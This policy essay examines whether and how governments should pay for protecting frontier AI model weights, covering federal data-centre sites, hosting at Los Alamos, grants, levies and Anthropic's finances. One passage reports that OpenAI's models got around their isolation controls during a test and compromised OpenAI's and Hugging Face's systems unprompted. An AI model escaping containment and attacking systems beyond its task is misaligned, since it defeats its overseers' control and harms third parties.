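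Developers may need the state's help most with vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues designed five levels of checks that a private company could run, up to interviews with a candidate's references and close monitoring of work on sensitive systems. They left open whether any private system could keep out a trained spy. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the industry, even apart from their citizenship rules. Nevo cites nuclear plants as a precedent for special screening, which might require changes to employment law.

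In these cases the developer mainly lacks access, legal permission or secret knowledge, which it can't buy. The government could therefore charge a rich company the full cost of a test or background check without reducing the added protection. The main limit may be the number of skilled people, since testing six developers every quarter would require 24 major operations a year.

### Equipment inside one company

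The draft SL5 standard would require extensive physical work. Developers would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside SL5's offline network. Each enclave would be in a single building, have shielded racks and double-doored entrances, and run only approved software.

The connection out of an enclave would also have a physical speed limit. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries at most 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder would need more than seven months to send them all out. A slow connection is cheap to buy, but the expense comes from slowing down the researchers who have to work with it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may also make training across several sites impractical.

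Public money adds the least protection when it pays for equipment that a developer has already committed to provide. A developer that has promised ASL-3 protection already has to defend against criminals and dishonest employees, so a grant for those measures would mostly replace its own money. Equipment to defend against a targeted attack by a major state is a better candidate for funding, at least until the developer commits to that as well. Awarding grants on this basis gives developers an incentive to promise less, because they can then show a larger gap for the government to fill.

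Some proposals would reward companies for reaching a given security level instead of paying for their security purchases. Thiergart suggested cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, proposed "Special Compute Zones", where federal help with energy and land would make strong security "a sensible commercial decision" (IFP 2025). IFP would also use the Defense Production Act to prioritize orders for gas turbines.

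A faster permit could be worth more to a developer than a typical grant. *Compute in America*, a talk on the same idea, blames slow permits largely on agencies' efforts to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a developer has spent $2 billion on an unfinished data centre and pays 10% a year in financing, a six-month delay costs it $100 million, so it might accept expensive security requirements to avoid the delay. The exemption would cost the Treasury little, although people living nearby could lose some of the protection that the rules gave them. A developer that already met the security requirements would get the faster permit without buying anything new.

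### A matched project

Without public help, a hypothetical developer fitting out a data hall for an unreleased model would spend $250 million on security, enough to stop criminals, dishonest staff and most spies. For $400 million, the hall could also resist the most serious state operations. The extra protection would be worth $90 million to the developer and $200 million to everyone else. Its total value exceeds the additional $150 million cost, but its value to the developer doesn't, so the developer wouldn't buy it alone.

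A 50% match gives very different results depending on what the government agrees to match:

| What the government matches | Public money | Developer's own money | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the whole project | $200 million | $200 million | 0.75 |
| Half of the additional $150 million | $75 million | $325 million | 2 |
| Half of an inflated claim of $250 million | $125 million | $275 million | 1.2 |
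| Half of the additional $150 million, which the developer had already planned to spend | $75 million | $325 million | 0 |

The first three cases produce the same hall, but matching the whole project costs the public $125 million more than matching only the additional protection, and lets the developer cut its own spending by $50 million. The baseline of $250 million therefore deserves scrutiny. Officials could set it from budgets and security commitments that predate the grant programme, since these would be harder to manipulate than a figure in an application.

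In the second case, the developer is only $15 million better off. If inspections and reporting cost it $20 million, it will refuse unless the government pays just over 53% of the additional cost.

Slower research could matter much more. Thiergart said that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. If research delays from working in the hall cost the developer $100 million, it would turn down the additional protection even if the government paid all $150 million, because the protection would be worth only $90 million to it.

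A developer might still agree to build the protection and leave it switched off. This would provide the option Nevo describes, but the grant agreement would have to specify beforehand when the developer must turn the protection on, such as when a model can do most of the developer's research by itself, and who decides that this has happened. The government could also withhold part of the money until the developer moves the weights into the protected system.

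## Federal sites and government-hosted computing for AI

The developer in the last example fitted out a secure hall on its own property. A government could instead offer the developer space on a military base or nuclear site that already has fences, armed guards and heavy power lines. The developer would receive no money, but it would not have to pay for those things itself.

A government can provide sites or computing for AI in at least three ways. It can lease land to a company that builds and runs its own data centre, and the company then controls the computers and the model weights. It can host a company's model on a government computer, so that federal staff guard that copy. The government and the company can also build a facility together and share the cost and control. The difference matters because a government that only leases out land has no say over the data centre's passwords,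 staff or software unless the lease gives it one.

### Two executive orders

On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each for large AI data centres. Developers would pay to build, run and maintain the data centres, and would have to bring enough clean power to match their use. In exchange for land and quicker permits, developers would also have to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that expressly covered model weights, and help assess how models developed there might affect national security.

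President Trump revoked that order in July 2025, before any company had won a site under it. His replacement order mainly aims to speed up permits. It allows the Commerce Department to support large data centre projects with loans, grants and tax incentives, and it tells the Pentagon to lease out suitable land on bases, subject to security and force protection. It does not require protection of model weights. "Force protection" means keeping troops and bases safe, so that condition may protect the base from risks posed by the data centre more than it protects the data centre from spies.

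Agencies can still write security duties into each lease. But a developer can now get a site without them.

### Which sites have developers

The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025. In July it picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By early October it had asked for proposals for all but Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). In March 2026 the department announced a project at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. The Army chose its first two developers the same month.

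| Site | Developer | Planned size | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | Lease unsigned in August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | Lease unsigned in August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Selected for lease talks in July 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 3 gigawatts on 1,384 acres | Selected for exclusive talks in March 2026 |
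| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Selected for exclusive talks in March 2026 |

A company selected for a federal site may still not have a lease. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes both of the Army's selections as conditional. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains U.S. nuclear weapons, stressed that its selection of Amentum was not a final award. According to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, the Energy Department turned down the Oak Ridge proposals, at least for now, to concentrate on signing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases.

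The Army is offering land at nine more bases for data center projects, with bids due by January 18, 2027, according to Cook (2026) in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. It wants power plants as much as computers, and will not accept a proposal for a data centre alone, according to the notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. The Air Force has also sought developers for at least eight bases. Most of the newer military projects still had no contract when 李 described them in *以土地换算力* ("trading land for computing power"), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

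Some plans look unsettled even where a developer is in place. 李 puts the investment at Fort Bliss at about $2 billion. The Paducah project costs more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, including its power plant. At that rate, 3 gigawatts would cost over $160 billion, so the $2 billion can cover only a small first phase. In April the Army had not decided where the power would come from (Texas Tribune, 2026).

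Most of these developers are investors, property companies or contractors. An AI company would come in later as a tenant and would hold the model weights. A security duty in the federal lease would protect the weights only if the developer had to pass it on to the tenant. At Portsmouth the tenant is OpenAI, which plans to rent about 8 of the 10 gigawatts for 20 years. But Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found that it was unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would stand on federal land. SB Energy's permit applications show several data centres on about 1,000 acres of private land nearby.

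The public terms contain little detail on security. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the jobs, gas turbines and batteries planned for Paducah but no rules for protecting computers or models. Any lease at Savannah River must pass safety and security evaluations, which NNSA did not describe. At the nine Army bases, the leased site must restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days, which is useful for a base but does not prevent the theft of model weights.

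In a May 2026 letter to the Army, El Paso's congresswoman, Rep. Escobar, listed "security implications" among local concerns about the Fort Bliss data center (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*).

### What the land and services are worth

Neither the Energy Department nor NNSA gave a rent figure when it announced its developers. According to MeriTalk, the companies at Fort Bliss and Dugway must pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centres, with no upfront cost to taxpayers. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports 50-year leases. 李 writes that the developers pay nothing for the land and that the Army gets computing in return.

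This need not be a subsidy at all. The law on leasing military land requires tenants to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind, and computing can be a payment in kind. Mining companies have a similar deal at four Army bases, where they will pay rent by funding and carrying out infrastructure work, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Army Announces Base Lease Agreements with Critical Minerals*. To find out whether a company gets a subsidy, one has to put a price on both sides of the deal:

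subsidy = market price of the land and services − value of what the company pays

Suppose a base supplies a developer with the following each year:

| | Market price | Amount the developer would have bought anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Land | $6 million | $6 million |
| Power connection | $12 million | $12 million |
| Guards and fences | $8 million | $3 million |
| Staff vetting | $2 million | Nothing |
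| Total | $28 million | $21 million |

The developer pays $5 million in rent and gives the Army computing that would cost $11 million elsewhere, for a total of $16 million. The subsidy is therefore $28 million − $16 million, or $12 million a year. It produces $7 million of protection that the developer would not have bought, so *A* is 7/12, or about 0.6. If the base supplied only the land and the power connection, and charged $6 million for them, the subsidy would still be $12 million but *A* would be zero.

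The market price can be very hard to estimate. The Energy Department expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Few companies would pay much for contaminated ground, but one in a hurry might pay a great deal for the site's spare transmission capacity, water and fibre-optic cables. An appraiser who compared Paducah with nearby farmland would therefore miss most of the subsidy.

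If soldiers already patrol a base, guarding one more building may cost the Army almost nothing, even though a private company would charge $8 million. The developer then receives a subsidy worth $8 million, while taxpayers bear only the Army's extra cost. That difference is a good reason to use a military base, provided that the soldiers actually watch the building.

The table also leaves out the value of opening sooner, which was $100 million for six months in the earlier example of a half-built $2 billion data centre. That is more than eight years of this subsidy.

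Tax breaks should also be counted net of what the company pays in return. Draft terms published by Pike County (2026), where the Portsmouth site is, would exempt each data centre building from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay local schools and other public bodies $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 planned buildings. The net value of the exemption depends on how much tax the buildings would otherwise owe. If that tax would average $100 million a year, the payments would cancel out the exemption, but at $150 million a year the company would come out $750 million ahead.

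### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Hosting gives the government much more control than a lease does. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, agreed to run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

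When a federal laboratory hosts a company's AI model on a classified network, the company gives the laboratory a copy of the model's weights, and the laboratory loads them onto a machine cut off from the public internet. Scientists with security clearances then query the model from inside the classified network. To steal that copy, a thief would have to get past the laboratory's guards, personnel vetting and network isolation, and no private data centre can buy quite the same combination.

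The copy of OpenAI's model at Los Alamos is in addition to the copies OpenAI still needs to serve its customers and develop new models, and those are no safer than before. The laboratory's protection mostly offsets a risk that the arrangement creates, since every extra copy gives thieves another target. This looks less like a subsidy to OpenAI than like a government securing something it has acquired. If OpenAI charges the laboratory less than its usual price, OpenAI is subsidizing the government.

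The government will soon be able to host more AI computing. NNSA (2026) plans two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's technology. Los Alamos and Sandia will also lead 13 projects in the Genesis Mission, a $5 billion Energy Department programme that uses AI for research in areas such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations to support the programme, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agreements are meant to speed up science, but as a side effect they may bring more AI models onto protected government sites.

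### Nevo's government-owned data centres

Some new government computers are joint ventures with private companies. Under a $1 billion partnership announced in October 2025, the chipmaker AMD and its partners supply machines and capital for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, the Energy Department houses them, and both sides use them. Nevo would apply a similar idea to security. He argued in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations, and that nobody was likely to build one without government support.

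Nevo's plan has three stages. In the first, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and CAISI would study whether they could refit an existing government or commercial building, and work out the construction rules, the legal powers and who would operate the site.

The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then fund or run small prototypes that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. This would require far fewer chips than training would, and far fewer researchers would need access to the system. Staff would use the prototypes to test equipment and learn to operate it. In the meantime, the sites could be used for sensitive government work, and they could house a new model in an emergency if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous enough to need that protection.

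If the prototypes worked, the government and industry would jointly build full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and a public-private partnership would operate them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. The Pentagon would handle physical security, intelligence agencies would look for spies, and only vetted people needed to run the site could enter.

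Building a prototype first makes sense given how little anyone knows about SL5. If a $500 million prototype had a 10% chance of stopping the government from spending $20 billion on a design that doesn't work, the expected saving would be $2 billion, four times the prototype's cost. Los Alamos may already have some of the experience a prototype would provide, since it runs a private company's model on a classified network.

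Nevo does not say how the government and developers would split the cost. The formula above still applies. If developers paid the full market price for their space, there would be no subsidy, but the country would still have a kind of protection that nobody sells today. If they got the space free, much of the subsidy would pay for chips and electricity they would have bought anyway.

### What a guarded site leaves exposed

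A secure building protects only the copies inside it. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at five sites, each with an independent 10% chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41%. If the developer moves one copy to a federal site that nobody can break into, the chance falls only to 34%. Deleting three of the other four copies would lower it much further, to 10%.

The emergency shelter in Nevo's plan has the same weakness, because a spy may have copied the weights during training. The developer would also have to find and erase every backup and test version, as well as any copies on engineers' machines.

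Nevo's list of possible attacks, taken from RAND, includes several that a fence would not stop. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail an employee who lives in San Francisco and logs in remotely. It can tamper with software the developer downloads or with equipment from a supplier. It can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival model on the answers, without accessing the weights.

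Construction workers can also compromise a site's security. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, and it could not safely use the building as planned. A developer that wants SL5 has to control who works on the site, which is difficult when it is trying to finish quickly. OpenAI expects the Portsmouth campus to create 35,000 construction jobs by 2032.

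A data centre on federal land does not necessarily meet SL5. A commercial data centre on an Army base could lack both the isolated network and the layers of defence that SL5 requires. The soldiers at the gate control physical access to the base, which doesn't prevent someone from stealing data over a network.

### Extra protection or faster construction

The best argument for using federal sites is that they offer things no company can buy, as do test attacks by the NSA. A developer can hire armed guards but can't close the airspace above its buildings. Converge Digest reports that the Energy Department named its sites' "security posture" among their advantages, along with land and grid access.

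The argument is convincing for a model on a classified network and for the data centres Nevo describes, but much weaker for the leases. Officials want to speed up AI development and overcome local opposition to data centres, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). NNSA's aims for Savannah River are rapid construction, more power and innovative partnerships. It cites national security as a general benefit but does not mention preventing model theft. The Army began its leasing programme after a Trump executive order, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss*.

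Federal land is useful to a developer who wants to build quickly. About three in five American adults oppose new data centres in their area, according to a University of Pennsylvania poll that Cook cites. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums, although these don't apply in the city.

The private land at Portsmouth also suggests that the leases mainly help with construction. SB Energy has options to buy that land and planned to start building in October, so it apparently didn't need a fenced federal site to go ahead. It may have chosen the area for its power lines. If so, the project and whatever security OpenAI chooses to install would have existed without the federal lease.

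The government could still offer faster development in exchange for stronger security, as in the proposal for Special Compute Zones. A lease could require a named security level, bind the tenant as well as the developer, and let government testers try to break in before the tenant moves any model weights there. Biden's order went some way towards this. The Energy Department had not signed its two largest leases when Pounds reported on them, so it may still have had time to add such terms. Shielding a server room is much cheaper before the builders pour the concrete than afterwards.

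## Whether taxpayers should pay for security at wealthy AI companies

Some of the cheap federal land, test attacks and matching grants would go to companies far richer than a bus line or a rural telecom carrier. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering, a record for an IPO. It ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

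*Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares and existing shareholders sold the rest. The company therefore received about $79 billion before fees, enough to pay a $1 billion annual security bill for 79 years.

### What developers can afford

A government grant of $1 billion a year for Anthropic's security would be about 11 times what the whole port programme awarded in 2024, and about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year.

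The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which a quarterly payment of $250 million would not have covered. But the loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay for security, because it included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale.

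Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, and will probably run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more. A $1 billion security budget would add about 1.4% to the $70 billion. Anthropic could afford that even in a fairly bad year, though managers who suddenly had to save money might find security easier to cut than a signed lease.

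Anthropic's main competitors are also rich. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised about $75 billion in June and was worth close to $1.95 trillion in November. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. By contrast, investors valued the French developer Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, less than 1% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

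Figures for security spending are much harder to find. Nolan's account of Anthropic's costs covers computing, stock-based pay and charity, but not security. Without that number, officials can't tell whether $1 billion would double a developer's security budget or replace money the developer already planned to spend.

### The argument for public payment

The usual case for public money runs as follows:

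- The public would suffer much of the harm if someone stole a model's weights.
- Protection against the most capable states costs more than developers will choose to spend.
- A developer that spends heavily on security before its competitors do will fall behind them.
- Therefore, taxpayers should pay for at least part of the protection.

The point about public harm is probably right, although nobody knows how large the harm would be. The point may be a little weaker for Anthropic than for an ordinary company. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside those of other people the company affects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). They might therefore buy more security than profit alone would justify, though they decide how much more.

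Harm to outsiders is a reason for more security, whoever pays for it. A large enough fine would lead the company to build the secure data hall from the earlier example, just as a subsidy would, and the same is true of the port fence.

Who pays for security affects which models get built. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million from a new model, but protecting it properly would cost $60 million more than the protection is worth to the developer. The developer would drop the project if it had to pay, but would go ahead if the government paid the $60 million. The public would then have spent $60 million to enable a project worth $50 million to its owner. That might still be a good deal if customers gain far more from the model than they pay for it. Otherwise, making developers pay is a useful test of whether a model is worth its risks.

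The threat from hostile states comes closer to justifying taxpayer funding, because people normally expect a government to handle foreign attacks. Since 1967, American regulations have not required nuclear reactor owners to protect against attacks by enemies of the United States, though owners must pay for guards and barriers against saboteurs. By analogy, an AI developer would pay for protection against criminals and dishonest employees, and the government would pay for the extra defences needed against a top-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service.

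The analogy is imperfect because the armed forces would respond to a foreign state's bombing of a reactor from outside the plant, while defences against spies have to be built into the developer's own computers, buildings and hiring. Defence contractors are a closer parallel. They must protect secret designs from foreign spies, and they recover much of the cost through what they charge the government. Taxpayers therefore help pay for that security, but it protects something they are buying.

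### Delay as a cost of security

Public money could help with the competitive disadvantage that Nevo describes only to the extent that the disadvantage is financial. A grant can pay for a shielded room, for example, but it can't make up for lost research time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

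If the new model brought in $5 billion a quarter, slightly less than the rise in Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion in sales. A $1 billion grant would not cover that loss, and a larger one would mean taxpayers compensating a company for lost business. No grant could restore the lost time. The $2.3 billion is a rough estimate, since customers may buy later and some of the delay was for alignment rather than security.

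A LessWrong reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic, besides moving money, was shifting a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety work. A company with $146.6 billion available can hire more people, but only a limited number can do this work well.

Competition evidently didn't stop Anthropic from acting first. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the company's share prospectus that it would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators in. Amodei announced the delay about a month later. Since Anthropic did this without a subsidy, a grant for the same work would have paid for something the company did anyway.

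One delay by one unusually well-funded company doesn't refute the argument about competition. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can increasingly improve itself, so anything that slows its research affects a central part of its business plan.

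The penalty for a short delay may still be smaller than developers fear. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to 12 months. Taken literally, that means a six-week delay would erase 8% to 15% of the lead. PitchBook's analysts thought Anthropic's coding customers would be slower to leave because they had built its tools deep into their software.

If competition is the main obstacle, the government can remove much of it by requiring every developer to take the same measures at the same time. Such a rule costs taxpayers little and doesn't put any American company behind another, but it doesn't help against foreign developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a rule that delayed every American developer by six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A subsidy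 for the same measures would cause the same delay.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

The most prominent argument so far about public money for a rich AI developer was about its debts. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make lenders more willing to lend. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had made her point unclear.

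David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions.

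Altman did not rule out other kinds of government help. He said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, and that it could make sense for governments to build their own computing capacity. In late October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. This extension would be worth far more to OpenAI than any security grant described so far, and it would not require the company to protect its models.

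Sacks' reasoning applies to bankruptcy but not to theft. If one of five developers goes out of business, its customers can move to the other four. But a foreign state that steals one developer's weights has a frontier model, however good the other four companies' security is, which is a reason to make sure that none of the five has weak defences.

### Moral hazard

A loan guarantee creates moral hazard because lenders have less reason to ask whether a data centre will pay for itself. Paying carriers to replace risky equipment may also have created moral hazard. The prospect of a security grant can create similar moral hazard for a developer, even if the grant never arrives.

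Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on better security this year. If it waits a year, there is a 50% chance that the government will pay half, so waiting saves it $50 million on average. Going without the protection in the meantime raises its own expected losses from theft by $30 million and everyone else's by $100 million. The developer therefore gains $20 million on average by waiting, despite the larger expected losses to the public.

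Refusing claims for work that began before the grants were announced, as the port programme does, saves money but gives applicants a reason to wait. The government could reduce this problem by accepting such claims, but it would then pay for a good deal of security that developers had already decided to buy.

A firm promise never to pay would remove developers' reason to wait, if they believed it. Sacks' promise about bailouts was fairly believable because the country could survive the loss of one AI company. A promise to stand aside while a foreign state steals a model that can help build weapons is much harder to believe. Developers know the government might step in at the last moment, so avoiding moral hazard is another reason to set requirements early.

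### Who creates the risk

Critics of subsidies can also argue that developers should pay to control the danger they create, since they chose to train these models and expect to profit from them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares the models to nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and accuses AI companies of too often acting "in the best interest of their bottom line".

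The thief is also to blame, and society does not usually charge burglary victims for the police. But some risks come from the developer's own work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. No outside attacker shares the responsibility in a case like this, so it is hard to see why taxpayers should pay for stronger isolation.

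Subsidies can also strengthen companies that already dominate. A $400 million data hall costs 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer with Anthropic's sales and 40% for one with $1 billion in sales. If only frontier developers can apply for a grant, the government pays for the leaders' defences, while a smaller competitor must buy its own until it catches up. Officials who have spent billions protecting a company may also become reluctant to regulate it, as they might if the government owned shares in it.

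Mandates have a similar problem. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security rules could create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. They recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity to comply. A large developer that asks for strict rules may sincerely want better security, but it may also know that it can afford to comply more easily than its competitors.

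### Where public money has a better case

The strongest replies to these objections concern cases where a company's wealth isn't the issue, most obviously small developers. A government could pay 75% of the cost for a company with revenue below $500 million, reduce the share as revenue rises, and pay nothing above $10 billion. It would have to count a parent company's revenue too, or a trillion-dollar company could apply through a small subsidiary.

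There may be few suitable applicants for public security grants. A company that can train a frontier model has usually raised billions of dollars, and companies with less money are less likely to have a model that a foreign state would want to steal. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so those weights don't need protection from theft. A university group with a specialised biology model might be a better candidate, since the model could be dangerous and the group could have almost no money to protect it.

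There is good reason to fund research collectively when every developer can use it, as in the earlier example of a $60 million method for checking software, which no single company would fund. But a government could require the five developers that benefit to share the cost. Taxpayers have a better reason to contribute if the same research also protects hospitals, banks and power grids. In its policy paper, OpenAI calls on governments to "catalyze investment in cybersecurity", and the problems it mentions, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, extend beyond AI companies.

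The most interesting reply is that paying for security could get it in place sooner than a mandate would. Congress may take years to pass a law, and regulators then need time to write the rules. Suppose the government could pay $150 million to have a developer protect its weights two years before a mandate would require it, and that a theft would cost outsiders $10 billion. The payment breaks even if the protection lowers the chance of theft by 0.75 percentage points in each of those years (150 / (2 × 10,000)). That doesn't seem hard to achieve for a model that foreign intelligence services badly want.

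The calculation assumes that the developer would not have acted sooner on its own and that the grant arrives promptly, but neither is certain. Transit agencies in the riskiest regions waited an average of 20 months for permission to start work on their 2006 grants, and many small telecom carriers were still removing Huawei equipment six years after Congress created the fund to pay for the removal. A payment for speed would need a short contract, a fixed date and payment only after the protection passes a test.

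### Mandates, levies, loans and contracts

Governments have several other ways to divide the bill:

| Tool | Who pays | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Developers, their shareholders and customers | The same minimum protection at every developer | Slow to pass, and hard on small firms |
| Industry levy | Developers, in proportion to their size or risk | Shared research, inspections and test attacks | Companies dispute who should pay and how much |
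| Repayable loan | The developer, plus taxpayers if it defaults | Earlier work at firms short of cash | Doesn't make an unprofitable measure profitable |
| Contract cost recovery | Taxpayers, as customers | Strong protection for models the government uses | Covers only a small part of a developer's business |

OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Anthropic's proposed federal framework includes security requirements for model weights, outside evaluators and a power to block risky models, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The framework would also require developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days. These requests from two leading developers weaken the claim that developers will accept strong security only if someone pays them, although companies often support regulation in general and then oppose the details.

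*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that national laboratories, intelligence agencies and other public bodies agree on hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check compliance. The six-month deadline is ambitious, given how long the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went without an update.

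A levy on AI developers would be a natural way to pay those examiners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and American air passengers pay $5.60 for each one-way trip towards airport security. If inspections, shared research and quarterly test attacks for AI cost $600 million a year, and the developers covered had combined revenue of $200 billion, a levy of 0.3% would pay for everything. Anthropic's share would be about $204 million.

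A levy based on revenue would be easy to calculate but wouldn't track risk very well. A developer with a dangerous unreleased model and few customers would pay little. A levy based on the computing used for training might track risk better, but it would also charge companies that publish their weights and so have much less need for protection against theft. Lawmakers can also divert the proceeds, as Congress did in 2013 when it assigned part of the air passenger fee to reducing the deficit.

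Loans suit a company that wants security but lacks the cash. They wouldn't help the port terminal in the original example, because its fence would still be a bad investment with borrowed money. A loan also wouldn't change much at a developer with $146.6 billion available. If such a company can borrow $1 billion at 5% and the government offers 4.5%, the subsidy is worth $5 million a year.

Public loans to young companies have had mixed results. The Department of Energy lent the carmaker Tesla $465 million in 2010, and Tesla repaid it with interest in 2013. The department also guaranteed $535 million for Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost most of the money. When a borrower succeeds, shareholders keep all the gains beyond the interest paid to the public. A government could recover more from successful developers by charging a higher rate to those whose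 revenue passes some threshold.

Contract cost recovery is already normal in defence. A contractor pools company-wide expenses such as security, and the government pays a portion based on its share of the contractor's business. That share is small for AI developers. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, about 0.3% of a year's revenue at its recent rate. Even if the whole contract fell in one year, the government would pay only about $3 million of a $1 billion security budget. Nevo cites a rise of almost 1,200% in AI-related federal contracts in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. Even if a company with Anthropic's revenue won all of that work, it would do less than 7% of its business with the government.

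An agency can get more from a contract by ordering the protection it wants and paying the full extra cost. If the Pentagon needs a model that the best foreign intelligence services can't steal, it could pay to have that model trained and stored in a secure facility from the start. Protecting only the finished copy would cost much less, but thieves could still go after the developer's other copies.
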